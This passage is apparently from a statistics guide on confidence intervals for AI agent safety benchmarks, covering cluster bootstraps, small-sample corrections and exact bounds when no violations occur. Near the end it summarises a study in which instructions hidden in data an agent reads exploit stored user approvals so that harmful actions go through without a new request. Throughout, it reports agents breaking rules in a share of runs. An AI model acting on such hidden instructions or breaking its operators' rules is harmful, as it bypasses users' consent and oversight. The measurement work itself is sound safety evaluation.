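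### Runs, scenarios or both

An analyst could also resample the runs, either instead of the scenarios or within each drawn scenario. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) describes a software package for grouped data, such as pupils in schools, and covers all three options: drawing only schools, drawing only pupils within fixed schools, and drawing schools and then pupils within each drawn school.

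In the two-stage bootstrap, after drawing a scenario with m runs, the analyst draws m of those runs with replacement. This counts part of the variation between runs twice, as a short derivation shows, even though a real repetition of the study would also have new scenarios and new runs. W is again the variance of runs within a scenario, and B is the variance of the true violation probabilities between scenarios.

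1. As derived earlier, the observed scenario averages have variance B + W/m, where W/m is the chance variation from having only m runs.
2. Drawing whole scenarios reproduces this variance of B + W/m, apart from a factor of (G − 1)/G, which is 0.975 for 40 scenarios. The chance variation between runs is therefore already included.
3. Drawing runs again within a scenario adds the observed p(1 − p)/m. On average, the observed p(1 − p) is (m − 1)/m times the true within-scenario variance, so the second stage adds (m − 1)/m × W/m.

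The result, again apart from the factor (G − 1)/G in the first part, is

variance of the two-stage bootstrap = (B + W/m)/G + (m − 1)/m × W/(Gm)

The second term is the excess, which is zero with one run per scenario. The scheme counts the within-scenario contribution one and a half times with two runs, and nearly twice with many runs. That contribution shrinks as the number of runs per scenario, m, grows, so the excess is largest in absolute terms at m = 2.

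The next table applies each scheme to Gemini's 80 runs. Resampling runs alone can mean drawing from all 80 runs as one pool or drawing within each scenario, so the table includes both. All intervals are percentile intervals calculated from the published counts, and the formulas omit the factor (G − 1)/G.

| Scheme | Variance it reproduces | Interval for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Runs drawn from one pool | (B + W)/(Gm) | 32.5–55.0% |
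| Runs drawn within fixed scenarios | (m − 1)/m × W/(Gm) | 38.8–48.8% |
| Whole scenarios | (B + W/m)/G | 30.0–57.5% |
| Scenarios, then runs (two-stage) | (B + W/m)/G + (m − 1)/m × W/(Gm) | 28.8–58.8% |

Resampling runs within fixed scenarios gives too narrow an interval, even for a claim about only those 40 scenarios. With two runs per scenario, it reproduces only half the variance, so the standard error is 2.3 points instead of the correct 3.3. If each scenario has m runs, drawing m − 1 runs from each corrects this. For Gemini, which has two runs per scenario, that means drawing one.

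Two-stage resampling moves each of Gemini's limits outwards by only one step, but it conflicts with ODCV-Bench's design. Each scenario is run once with the Mandated wording and once with the Incentivized wording, and these are fixed conditions rather than random repetitions. A second stage would draw the same wording twice in half the cases and omit the other, even though the design always includes both.

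A related problem appears when the statistic is the intraclass correlation r itself. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) warns that the second stage can draw the same observation twice, which makes members of a cluster look more alike than they are. The bias is worst in small clusters. The paper recommends drawing only clusters, or only the top-level units when the data have three levels.

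How much the excess matters for a violation rate depends on r as well as m. The following table uses the formulas above to show how much wider the two-stage interval is than the scenario-level one when the number of scenarios is large.

| Intraclass correlation r | 2 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 21% | 31% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 23% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.65 (Gemini) | 5% | 4% | 1% |
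| 0.9 | 1% | 1% | under 1% |

When r is 0.3 or more, as in most of the agent data described earlier, the relative excess is modest even at two or three runs, where it is greatest. It remains large for many runs only when runs of the same scenario barely resemble each other.

### Evidence from simulations

Three studies tested resampling schemes on simulated data, where the true rate is known, and they appear to disagree.

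D'Oro and colleagues simulated DigiWorld with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three rollouts (their word for runs) per configuration. A configuration sets such things as the app's data and colours. They took the success rates and the noise levels from real evaluations. True success probabilities varied far more between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.25, than between configurations of one scenario, where it was 0.05. In 200 simulated studies, their nominal 95% intervals had these coverages:

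| Levels resampled | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | 17% |
| Rollouts and configurations | 56% |
| Rollouts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

An interval that contains the true value 17% of the time is nearly useless, and adding configurations doesn't come close to fixing it. Drawing scenarios is clearly necessary. The simulation doesn't show whether the other two levels still contribute anything once scenarios are drawn, because D'Oro and colleagues added scenarios last and never tested them alone. It therefore can't support their conclusion that all the levels are necessary.

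A rough calculation from their noise levels suggests that intervals from resampling only scenarios would have covered the true value about 93% of the time. Most of the shortfall from 95% comes from having only eight scenarios in each app. With 200 simulated studies, a coverage estimate near 95% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so even a direct comparison could hardly have distinguished the two schemes.

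Their second simulation shows that resampling every level can make intervals too wide. In one condition, success rates did not differ between the scenarios of an app, so chance in the rollouts was the main source of variation. The 95% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time when only rollouts were resampled, and 100% of the time, at nearly five times the width, when all levels were. Coverage rose above the 95% target because each extra level counted the same chance variation again.

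Indeed, the job-search company, compared the schemes directly in a post on its engineering blog. It simulated a model that sorts inputs into four categories with a true accuracy of 70%, and it built 2,000 data sets for each setting. These are the results for 200 inputs, with five runs per input except in the first row:

| Variant | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| One run per input | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
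| One random run from each drawn input | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| All runs of each drawn input (scenario-level) | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Inputs, then runs (two-stage) | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Most common label of the five runs | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

Recalculation supports the simulation's results. Indeed's published table of correct and incorrect labels gives an accuracy of 70% and an r of about 0.025. For two, three and five runs, the formula above predicts that two-stage intervals will be 21%, 27% and 31% wider than scenario-level ones, and Indeed's are 22%, 27% and 31% wider.

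The choice of r limits the result. At 0.025, hardly any input was harder than another, which is close to the worst case for the two-stage scheme. The paper acknowledges that this choice accentuates the differences between the methods and that they converge as r rises. It also never used fewer than 100 inputs. The excess it measured is real, but it would be about 5% rather than 22% on a safety benchmark with an r of 0.65 and two runs per scenario.

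Two of Indeed's other variants look reasonable but can give misleading intervals. The first keeps one random run from each drawn input, which makes the interval as wide as if the team had run each input once, although the estimate benefits from all five runs. The second takes the most common label for each input, which measures something other than the violation rate. If an agent breaks a rule in 30% of runs in every scenario, a majority of five runs will be violations in only 16% of scenarios. The resulting interval could be accurate for that 16% and still miss the 30% violation rate.

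*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) partly supports two-stage resampling. It concerns text classifiers, where one person often writes several of the texts. In the simulation, a classifier labelled 90% of texts correctly on average, its accuracy varied from person to person, and r was about 0.11. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts each, and compared resampling people with all their texts to resampling people and then their texts. Anglin also tested a corrected version of each method, which adds an artificial person with one correct and one incorrect label before resampling.

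With about three texts per person, the corrected method that draws whole people had coverage close to 95%, while the corrected two-stage version was consistently above 95% and had wider intervals. With about 30 texts per person, the two-stage version came closer to 95%. At 20 people, its coverage was 94.7%, compared with 91.7% for drawing whole people, both with the correction. Anglin therefore recommends drawing whole people when each has only a few texts, and prefers either a formula adjusted for clustering or the two-stage bootstrap when each has more.

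This seems to contradict the derivation, in which the second stage always adds variance that doesn't belong there. Two errors probably offset each other. With only 20 clusters, a bootstrap interval has to be roughly 10% wider to reach its nominal coverage. At 30 texts per person and an r of 0.11, the second stage adds about 10% to the width. At three texts per person, it adds about 22%, which is too much.

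The offset would not carry over to most agent benchmarks. If a team runs 20 scenarios 20 times each and r is 0.65, the second stage widens the interval by about 1%, so nearly all of the shortfall remains.

Both schemes are in use. Like DigiWorld, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a study of whether agreement between answers signals correctness, resamples in two stages. It draws from 53 clusters and then from the cases within each, and repeats this 2,000 times. Most of the safety benchmarks discussed so far draw whole scenarios or source tasks. This is the better default for a violation rate because it counts the variation between runs only once and keeps deliberate pairs, such as ODCV-Bench's two wordings, together.

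An analyst with only 15 or 20 scenarios needs a wider interval than this default provides. Adding a second stage can't reliably make up for the shortage of scenarios, because the width it adds depends on the number of runs and how similar they are.

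## When there are too few scenarios for the bootstrap

The percentile interval from the scenario-level bootstrap is too narrow when a benchmark has few scenarios. Adding runs or bootstrap repetitions does not fix this, because the error comes from the small number of scenarios, G.

### Why the interval is too narrow

The bootstrap treats the benchmark's scenarios as the whole population. Scenario averages lie closer to their own mean than to the true rate, which is why the usual variance formula divides the sum of squared deviations by G − 1. The bootstrap in effect divides by G, which multiplies the standard error by √((G − 1)/G) and so makes it too small.

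The percentiles add a second error. Resampled rates are roughly normally distributed, so the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles lie about 1.96 standard errors from the estimate. With few scenarios, they should lie farther out, following the t distribution, at 2.78 standard errors for 5 scenarios, 2.26 for 10 and 2.02 for 40.

Hesterberg (2014) tabulates both factors in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*. Their product is the width of the percentile interval relative to the t interval. The last column follows from his error rates and holds for normally distributed data.

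| Scenarios | Factor from dividing by G | Factor from normal percentiles | Relative width | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 0.63 | 84.6% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 0.82 | 90.4% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.91 | 92.8% |
| 40 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 0.96 | 94.0% |

*DMAIC-Bench* found that its own percentile intervals had 91% coverage with 12 cases and 92% with 15, which fits this pattern. These figures come from simulated cases that matched the sizes and rates of the benchmark's real ones. The calculation behind the table predicts about the same coverage as the simulations, so narrowness alone can account for the shortfall. A t interval with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of cases reached 93% to 95% coverage.

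The correction moves the confidence limits reported in *DMAIC-Bench* by at most three points. Experts judged that agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports at 47% of the decision points where the agents should have stopped or changed course. The percentile interval for that rate is 31% to 61%, and the t interval is 30% to 64%. For Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview on ODCV-Bench, which has 40 scenarios, the correction changes the interval from 30.0–57.5% to 29.2–58.3%.

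### Skewed outcomes

Adding scenarios quickly reduces the bootstrap interval's excess narrowness, but it reduces the effect of skew more slowly. When an agent breaks rules in a minority of scenarios, most scenario averages are zero and a few are high. A sample that misses some of the high ones underestimates both the rate and its standard error. The interval is then both too low and too short, so a correct interval has to extend further above the estimate than below it.

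The percentile interval is asymmetric in the right direction, but Hesterberg shows that it makes only about a third of the necessary correction, and an ordinary t interval makes none. With either interval, the upper limit for a low violation rate tends to be too low, which is more dangerous in a safety benchmark than a limit that is too high.

On ODCV-Bench, for example, GPT-5.5 committed violations under both wordings in 6 scenarios, under one wording in 5 and under neither in 29. The skewness of its 40 scenario averages is 1.33. (Skewness is 0 for symmetric data and 2 for the exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed.) Hesterberg gives an approximation for the error that skewness causes in a t interval. For data like GPT-5.5's, the approximation implies that the whole interval falls below the true rate in about 4.2% of studies and above it in about 0.8%, when each figure should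 be 2.5%. The two still add up to 5%, so a check of overall coverage would not reveal the problem.

### The t interval on scenario averages

The simplest alternative to the bootstrap is a t interval, which needs no resampling. The analyst takes the mean of the scenario averages and adds and subtracts t standard errors, where t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom for G scenarios. This method gave 27% plus or minus 31 points in the earlier example of ten scenarios, three with 18 violations in 20 runs and seven with none.

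This removes both sources of narrowness. The multiplier is exactly right only for normal data, which scenario averages never are, but Hesterberg argues that using it still helps in practice. The t interval is always symmetric and can extend below 0% or above 100%, which is why its lower limit in that example is −4%.

Averaging scenarios also gives each of them equal weight. If the published rate gives equal weight to runs, the standard error has to do the same. With vᵢ violations in the nᵢ runs of scenario i, N runs in all and an overall rate p, it becomes

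standard error = √( G/(G − 1) × Σ(vᵢ − p·nᵢ)² ) / N

This handles mild differences in run counts well, but when the differences are large, the t multiplier is too small. Suppose 19 scenarios have 5 runs each and a twentieth has 95. If all runs of a scenario agree, the benchmark carries as much information as 3.8 scenarios of equal size, but the t multiplier is still based on 19 degrees of freedom. MacKinnon (2014), in *Wild Cluster Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, warns that in regressions, too, intervals of this type contain the true value less often than they should when clusters are few or differ widely in size.

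An analyst who prefers the bootstrap can get the same widening by reading more extreme percentiles from the same resamples. Hesterberg calls this the expanded percentile interval. It replaces the 2.5th percentile with the 0.1st for 5 scenarios, the 0.9th for 10, the 1.6th for 20 and the 2.0th for 40, and raises the upper percentile by the same amount. Its limits always stay between 0 and 100%. It corrects for skew no more than the ordinary percentile interval, which does so only partly.

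### The studentised bootstrap

The studentised bootstrap, or bootstrap t, replaces the textbook t distribution with one estimated from the benchmark's own data:

1. Calculate the violation rate p and its standard error SE from the original data.
2. Draw G scenarios with replacement, keeping all their runs, and calculate the rate p* and standard error SE* of the resample.
3. Store t* = (p* − p)/SE*.
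4. Repeat about 10,000 times and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t*, called q₁ and q₂.
5. Report the interval from p − q₂ × SE to p − q₁ × SE.

The upper percentile sets the lower limit, and the lower percentile sets the upper limit. When the data have a long right tail, resamples with a low rate also have a small standard error, which makes q₁ strongly negative and raises the upper limit. The method therefore corrects for skew as well as narrowness. In Hesterberg's simulations, it had the best coverage of seven methods on exponential data and did extremely well on normal data, even in very small samples.

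The bootstrap-t fails for violation rates when scenarios are few, because a resample can have a standard error of zero. In the ten-scenario example, 2.8% of resamples (0.7¹⁰) contain none of the three scenarios in which the agent misbehaves. Their rate and standard error are both zero, so t* is minus infinity. Since 2.8% is more than 2.5%, q₁ is also minus infinity and the interval has no upper limit. Many programs would drop these resamples without warning. The interval would then run from 2% to 54%, slightly narrower than the uncorrected percentile interval of 0% to 54%.

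The standard error in step 2 is easy to calculate for a plain rate. For a statistic whose standard error has no formula, the analyst has to run a second bootstrap inside every resample. With 10,000 outer resamples and only 100 inner ones for each, that takes about a million resamples.

A formula can stand in for the resampling. Hesterberg gives a skewness-adjusted t interval, in which t is the usual multiplier:

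p + SE × ( k(1 + 2t²) ± t ), with k = skewness/(6√G)

In his example with 1,664 observations, it closely matched the studentised bootstrap. For GPT-5.5, it gives an interval of 11.2% to 35.1%, which is as wide as the ordinary t interval of 9.3% to 33.2% but almost two percentage points higher.

### The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap

The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, usually shortened to BCa, keeps the ordinary resamples and changes which percentiles the analyst reads:

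1. Run the scenario-level bootstrap and store the rates.
2. Find the share of stored rates below the observed rate and convert it to a normal quantile z₀. A share of one half gives z₀ = 0.
3. Leave out each scenario in turn and recalculate the rate. With dᵢ as the mean of these G rates minus the i-th one, calculate the acceleration a = Σdᵢ³ / (6 × (Σdᵢ²)^1.5), which measures skew.
4. Replace the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with those at Φ( z₀ + (z₀ ± 1.96)/(1 − a(z₀ ± 1.96)) ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The minus signs inside the two brackets with 1.96 give the lower limit and the plus signs the upper.

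The method corrects for bias and skew but, as Hesterberg points out, not for intervals that are too narrow. An analyst could widen them with the same expansion used for percentile intervals.

With few scenarios, step 2 is easy to get wrong because many resamples have exactly the observed rate, and the result depends on whether those ties count as below it. For GPT-5.5, about 47% of resampled rates are lower than the observed rate and 9% are equal to it. Counting half the ties gives a z₀ of 0.04 and an interval of about 11% to 35%, from the 3.9th and 98.6th percentiles. Counting none of them gives a z₀ of −0.07, which almost exactly cancels the correction for skew and returns the interval to the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. In the ten-scenario example, the interval is 9% to 54% with half the ties and 0% to 45% with none.

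In Anglin's simulations of text classifiers with independent observations, BCa intervals improved on percentile intervals, but their coverage was still unreliable below 50 observations when the true rate was 90%, and below 75 when it was 95%. These cases correspond to violation rates of 10% and 5%. Because runs of the same scenario tend to agree, those sample sizes are more comparable to the number of scenarios than to the total number of runs.

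### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap leaves all scenarios in place and randomly reverses their deviations from the mean. Economists developed it for regressions with few clusters, such as states or provinces. For a plain violation rate, MacKinnon's procedure reduces to these steps:

1. Calculate the rate p and its standard error SE, using the formula for run-weighted rates above.
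2. Subtract p from every run's label (1 for a violation, 0 for none) to get its residual.
3. For each scenario, draw +1 or −1 with equal probability and multiply all residuals of that scenario by it.
4. Add p back, then calculate the new rate, its standard error and t* as in the studentised bootstrap.
5. Repeat, and turn the percentiles of t* into an interval in the same way.

Giving all runs of a scenario the same sign preserves the similarity between them. Each repetition also includes every scenario exactly once, with its original number of runs, so a large scenario can't appear three times or drop out. The artificial labels need not be 0 or 1. At a rate of 27%, for example, a violation with a reversed sign becomes −0.46. This doesn't interfere with calculating a mean, but the interval can extend below 0% or above 100%.

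For a plain rate, the method gains little over the t interval. The random signs are symmetric, so with equal run counts the interval is also symmetric and doesn't correct for skew. For GPT-5.5, an approximate calculation matches the t interval to within a tenth of a point. In the example of ten scenarios, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs, few enough to list them all, and the interval is 27% plus or minus 36 points, compared with 31 for the t interval. The interval is wider partly because many combinations give the same value, and the next smaller margin possible is 32 points.

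With fewer than about 12 scenarios, the small number of combinations can cause serious problems. MacKinnon describes a remedy that draws from six values (±√0.5, ±1 and ±√1.5) instead of two, which raises the number of combinations for five scenarios from 32 to 7,776. But in his simulations, the two-value version was slightly more accurate, even with nine clusters.

His simulations estimate the effect of a policy that applies to some clusters and not others, which is harder than estimating a single rate. This is similar to testing whether a feature present in some of a benchmark's scenarios changes the agent's behaviour. With 20 clusters of unequal size, the studentised wild bootstrap interval always contained the true effect more often than the t interval did. But when only one cluster had the policy, the two intervals contained the true effect 15% and 14% of the time. Neither method can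 therefore give a reliable interval for the effect of a feature that appears in only one of 20 scenarios.

MacKinnon also tests a slower version that finds each limit by generating artificial data in which a trial value is true, and adjusting that value until the observed result is just extreme enough to reject it. With a third of the clusters under the policy, this version had almost perfect coverage with 21 or more clusters, whereas the studentised version needed about 39 to do very well.

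### Respecting the limits of a rate

None of the four repairs was designed for a quantity that has to lie between 0 and 100%. Anglin tests one that was. It starts from the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the rate of n independent yes-or-no outcomes that pulls the centre towards 50% and never leaves the possible range. In place of n, the analyst enters an effective sample size that accounts for the clusters and for the t distribution:

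effective n = p(1 − p)/SE² × (1.96/t)²

The interval then follows from the usual Wilson formula, with n as this effective number and z = 1.96:

( np + z²/2 ± z√( np(1 − p) + z²/4 ) ) / ( n + z² )

In the ten-scenario example, the 200 runs have an effective n of 7.8 and the interval is 8% to 61%. In Anglin's simulation with about 30 texts per person, this method's coverage stayed close to 95% for samples of 5 to 50 people, while the uncorrected cluster bootstrap's fell below 90% with fewer than 20 people. But r was only about 0.11 in that simulation, compared with 0.65 for Gemini, so the results may not apply to agents that nearly always or never break a rule in a given scenario.

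The table applies the methods to the ten invented scenarios and to GPT-5.5. The BCa intervals count half the ties.

| Method | Ten scenarios, rate 27% | GPT-5.5, 40 scenarios, rate 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 0 to 54% | 10 to 34% |
| Expanded percentile | 0 to 63% | 10 to 34% |
| t on scenario averages | −4 to 58% | 9 to 33% |
| Skewness-adjusted t | 2 to 64% | 11 to 35% |
| BCa | 9 to 54% | 11 to 35% |
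| Wild cluster | −9 to 63% | 9 to 33% |
| Wilson with effective n | 8 to 61% | 12 to 35% |

With 40 scenarios, the choice of method changes a confidence limit by at most three percentage points, and the three methods that adjust for rates away from 50% nearly agree. With ten scenarios, the upper limits differ by ten points and the lower limits by 18. For a plain rate, the Wilson interval with an effective n is probably the best default, since it needs only a calculator and its limits always stay between 0% and 100%. The t interval is nearly the same when the rate is close to 50%.

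### Leaving out one scenario at a time

For this quick check, the analyst removes one scenario, recalculates the rate and its interval, then puts the scenario back and repeats with the next. If the benchmark has scenario families, the analyst removes one whole family at a time instead.

For Gemini, the violation rate stays between 42.3% and 44.9% whichever scenario is removed. In the ten-scenario example, removing one of the three bad scenarios lowers the rate from 27% to 20%, and removing a harmless one raises it to 30%. A claim that the agent breaks rules in more than a quarter of runs would therefore depend on a single scenario.

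Unequal run counts can make the effect much larger. In the benchmark where one scenario has 95 of the 190 runs, suppose the agent breaks the rule in all 95 of those runs and in 19 of the other 95. The violation rate is then 60% overall but 20% without the large scenario. Readers need to see both rates, because no interval method can correct for this dependence on one scenario.

The range of these rates shows how much the result changes when one scenario is left out. It is not a confidence interval, because a new study would replace all the scenarios. For Gemini, the range is 2.6 points wide, compared with 29 for the t interval. The standard error can still be calculated from the recalculated rates, as the square root of (G − 1)/G times the sum of their squared deviations from their mean. When every scenario has the same number of runs, this exactly equals the standard error from scenario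 averages, so comparing the two also checks the code.

### Simulating coverage

A second check tests the interval method itself. The analyst builds an artificial benchmark of the same size with a known true rate, runs the method on it thousands of times and counts how often the interval contains that rate. The artificial scenarios need violation probabilities that vary as much as the real ones. A beta distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1, can match any mean rate and any intraclass correlation r:

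```
for several rates and values of r near the estimates:
    a = rate * (1/r - 1)
    b = (1 - rate) * (1/r - 1)
    repeat 5,000 times:
        for each scenario:
            draw its violation probability from Beta(a, b)
            draw labels for its actual number of runs
        compute the interval from the simulated labels
        count it as containing the rate, too low or too high
```

Gemini's rate of 43.75% and r of 0.65 give a = 0.24 and b = 0.30. Because both are below 1, most simulated scenarios provoke a violation almost always or almost never. Anglin also draws each person's accuracy from a beta distribution. Bowyer and colleagues do the same for groups of questions, but they draw a new overall rate and degree of similarity for each setting. They found that neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave correct coverage in small data sets, one of their reasons for preferring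 Bayesian models.

Counting misses on each side separately matters because of skew, as GPT-5.5's case showed. Trying several rates matters because few scenarios allow few possible results. Take 20 scenarios in which the agent either always or never breaks the rule. The coverage can then be worked out exactly:

| Method | True rate 25% | True rate 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 96.2% | 91.3% |
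| t on scenario averages | 89.5% | 92.9% |

When the true violation rate is 25%, the percentile interval looks excellent and the t interval poor, but at 27% the order reverses. This happens because the interval limits can only take certain values, and a small change in the true rate moves it across one of them, changing how often the interval covers the true rate. A simulation run only at the observed rate could therefore favor either method by luck. Averaging over a range of nearby rates gives a much more stable comparison.

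The simulation's results depend on its model. The value of r is uncertain because it is estimated from the same few scenarios as the interval, so the analyst should include values well above and below the estimate. *DMAIC-Bench* avoids assuming a beta distribution by drawing from the profiles of its observed cases, but its simulated benchmarks then contain only cases like those already observed. Neither approach can show the effect of a type of scenario that the benchmark lacks.

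### Is there a minimum number of scenarios?

A common rule in statistics is to use ordinary t methods with 30 or more observations if the data are not too skewed. Hesterberg calls this rule imprecise and inadequate. He asked how many observations from an exponential distribution each method needs for its interval to miss the true mean between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side. The studentised bootstrap needed 101, the skewness-adjusted t interval 220, the percentile interval 2,383 and the ordinary t interval about 5,000.

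The number of scenarios needed depends on the skew of the data as much as on the method. By his formula, the number needed for a t interval grows with the square of the skewness. Data as skewed as Gemini's (skewness 0.24) would need about 65 scenarios to meet the same standard, while data as skewed as GPT-5.5's would need about 2,000. Both models ran on the same 40 scenarios, so no single minimum could suit both, even within one benchmark.

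A looser coverage standard requires fewer scenarios. In the *DMAIC-Bench* simulation, the t interval reached at least 93% overall coverage with 12 cases. For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard normal formula, without the t multiplier, had only 92.5% coverage with 100 questions when the true rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. They advised against using such formulas with fewer than a few hundred questions. The two results are compatible because the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues includes many rates close to 0 or 100%, where the normal formula performs worst.

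The evidence supports a minimum number of scenarios for a particular method better than a minimum for all benchmarks. An uncorrected percentile interval is hard to justify below about 40 scenarios, because the corrections take no extra work and its coverage is already below 93% at 20 scenarios, even for well-behaved data. With a suitable correction, coverage can be acceptable for ten scenarios or fewer, but the interval may be too wide to use. For example, if an agent always breaks the rule in two of five scenarios and never in the other three, the Wilson interval with an effective n runs from 6% to 87%.

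## When violations are rare or absent

Almost every method described so far fails when an agent breaks no rule in any run. The agent's scenario averages are all zero, so the standard error is zero and the t interval runs from 0% to 0%. The percentile interval does the same, because resampling 40 zeros yields only zeros. The studentised bootstrap and the Wilson interval with an effective sample size both require dividing zero by zero.

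These degenerate intervals, like the one from 80 to 80 points in *AgentS4D*, do not mean that the true violation rate is zero. Resampling can only draw on outcomes that occurred, and a rare violation may not have occurred yet. An agent that breaks rules in 5% of all scenarios has a 13% chance of completing 40 scenarios without a violation, and the chance rises to 67% if it breaks rules in only 1%.

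Degenerate intervals can greatly reduce a method's coverage. In simulations with independent texts, Anglin found that the percentile interval contained a true accuracy of 95% in only 66% of samples of 20 texts and 38% of samples of 10. At that accuracy, or a violation rate of 5%, 36% of samples of 20 and 60% of samples of 10 contain no errors, which is enough to explain the poor coverage.

### Two published cases

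Li and colleagues recorded no violations in Claude-Opus-4.7's 80 runs on ODCV-Bench, so the bootstrap interval for its violation rate is 0.0% to 0.0%. They added a note giving an exact upper bound of 8.81% so that readers wouldn't take this to mean zero uncertainty. The interval for the model's average severity is wider, at 0.00 to 0.04, but the published averages imply that this width comes from a single run with a score of 1.

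Claude-Opus-4.7's observed rate of zero also affects comparisons with other models. Llama-4-Maverick had the next-lowest violation rate, 16.2%, with an interval of 7.8% to 26.0%. The published interval for the difference between the two models is also 7.8 to 26.0 points, because Claude-Opus-4.7's rate is zero in every resample. The interval therefore omits all uncertainty about Claude-Opus-4.7's rate.

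The other case comes from *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that store a user's approvals. An approval given for one task can later let a harmful action through without the agent asking the user again. The study tested six models on 508 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. It ran each attack once with no earlier approvals and once with the approvals from 64 harmless tasks.

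For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the stored approvals raised the attack success rate by 35.1 percentage points, with a bootstrap interval of 30.6 to 39.5. No attack on Claude-Sonnet-5 succeeded in either condition. Zhang and colleagues report "Degenerate" instead of an interval for this result and treat the zero as a negative control. Omitting the interval avoids a false claim of certainty but leaves readers without an upper limit.

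### The exact bound

The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, provides that limit. It uses the binomial distribution directly instead of estimating a standard error. For a benchmark with G scenarios and no violations, the derivation takes three steps:

1. Let q be the chance that a new scenario produces at least one violation in its runs. The chance that it produces none is 1 − q.
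2. If the scenarios are independent draws, the chance that all G of them are clean is (1 − q)^G.
3. The larger q is, the less likely a clean benchmark becomes. The upper limit is the value of q at which this chance is only 2.5%, the share of error that a two-sided 95% interval allows on each side.

Solving (1 − q)^G = 0.025 gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/G)

With no violations in 40 scenarios, the upper limit on the violation rate is 8.81%. Counting the 80 runs instead would give 4.5%, but that assumes the two wordings of each scenario are independent, which they clearly aren't on ODCV-Bench.

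The bound applies to q, the proportion of scenarios with a violation, which Li and colleagues point out is a different quantity from the violation rates in the rest of their table. It also limits the violation rate per run. The share of runs with a violation is zero in a scenario without violations and at most one in any other, so the average share can't exceed q if every scenario has equal weight. The two are equal only if an agent that breaks a rule in one run of a scenario does so in every run of it.

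If a team runs each of the 40 scenarios 20 times instead of twice and finds no violations, the limit on q stays at 8.81%, but q now covers 20 chances to misbehave per scenario. The limit on the violation rate per run could be anywhere from 0.5%, if all 800 runs were independent, to 8.81%, if all runs of a scenario always agreed. A benchmark with no violations doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

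The lower limit of the confidence interval is always zero when a test finds no violations. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on estimating how often a model produces harmful text, lists this as one of its method's main limitations. One of the paper's tests produced no harmful samples, so the method could not show that the risk was above zero.

A team interested only in the upper limit can put the whole 5% of error on that side. For 40 scenarios with no violations, the one-sided limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%. The team has to choose the one-sided limit before it sees the results. If it normally reports two-sided intervals and switches only when it finds no violations, its coverage can fall below 95%. For example, coverage would be 92.7% at a true rate of 7.3%.

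### What counts as a clean unit

Scenario families matter here too. If 40 clean scenarios came from ten templates, G would be 10 and the upper limit 31%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems. The paper reports a control condition with no real signal, in which the evaluator raised no false alarm for any of 20 physical components. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance that the protocol had set in advance. Counting each component separately in each operating regime gives 54 units with no false alarms and an upper limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats this figure as descriptive only. With a 10% tolerance, the result would have passed if counted by component and regime but failed if counted by component alone.

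For Claude-Sonnet-5, treating the 508 attacks as independent would give a two-sided upper limit of 0.7% on the violation rate. That limit is too low because the attacks combine a limited set of user tasks and malicious goals within four simulated environments. For a claim about new environments, the sample is only four environments, all without violations, and the upper limit is 60%.

A result of zero violations can also rest on very few cases. Claude-Sonnet-5 attempted the harmful action in only one of the 508 cases. With approvals from 64 earlier tasks, that attempt went through without a new approval request but did not achieve the attacker's goal. The success rate among attempts that went through is therefore zero out of one, with an upper confidence limit of 97.5%. The evidence that this model rarely attempts such actions is much stronger than the evidence about what happens when it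 does.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same bound for false alerts on human-written texts. It requires the analyst to fix the sample size in advance and use test items that are independent of the data used to build the system. Shared authorship or a common origin of the prompts can invalidate the calculation. For an agent benchmark, a developer therefore can't correct the agent's behaviour on 40 scenarios, rerun them and apply the bound to the violation-free result.

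### How many clean scenarios a claim needs

To claim a rate below L with 95% confidence, a team needs more than ln(0.05)/ln(1 − L) scenarios, all without a violation. This comes from solving the one-sided formula for the number of scenarios. The table also gives the number needed for a two-sided interval, and for a one-sided claim when one scenario contains a violation.

| Claimed rate | Clean scenarios, one-sided | Clean scenarios, two-sided | Total scenarios if one has a violation, one-sided |
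|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 72 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 368 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 | 4,742 |

Claude-Opus-4.7's 40 scenarios without a violation therefore support the claim that its violation rate is below 10%, but not that it is below 5%. If one scenario had produced a violation, the 10% claim would have required 46 scenarios, more than ODCV-Bench contains.

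The rule of three is a shortcut for the one-sided bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the upper limit after G scenarios with no violations is roughly 3/G. For 40 scenarios, the rule gives 7.5%, compared with the exact 7.2%. For ten scenarios, it is less accurate, giving 30% instead of 26%, but it is always conservative because it overestimates the limit. For a two-sided interval, the numerator is 3.7 instead of 3.

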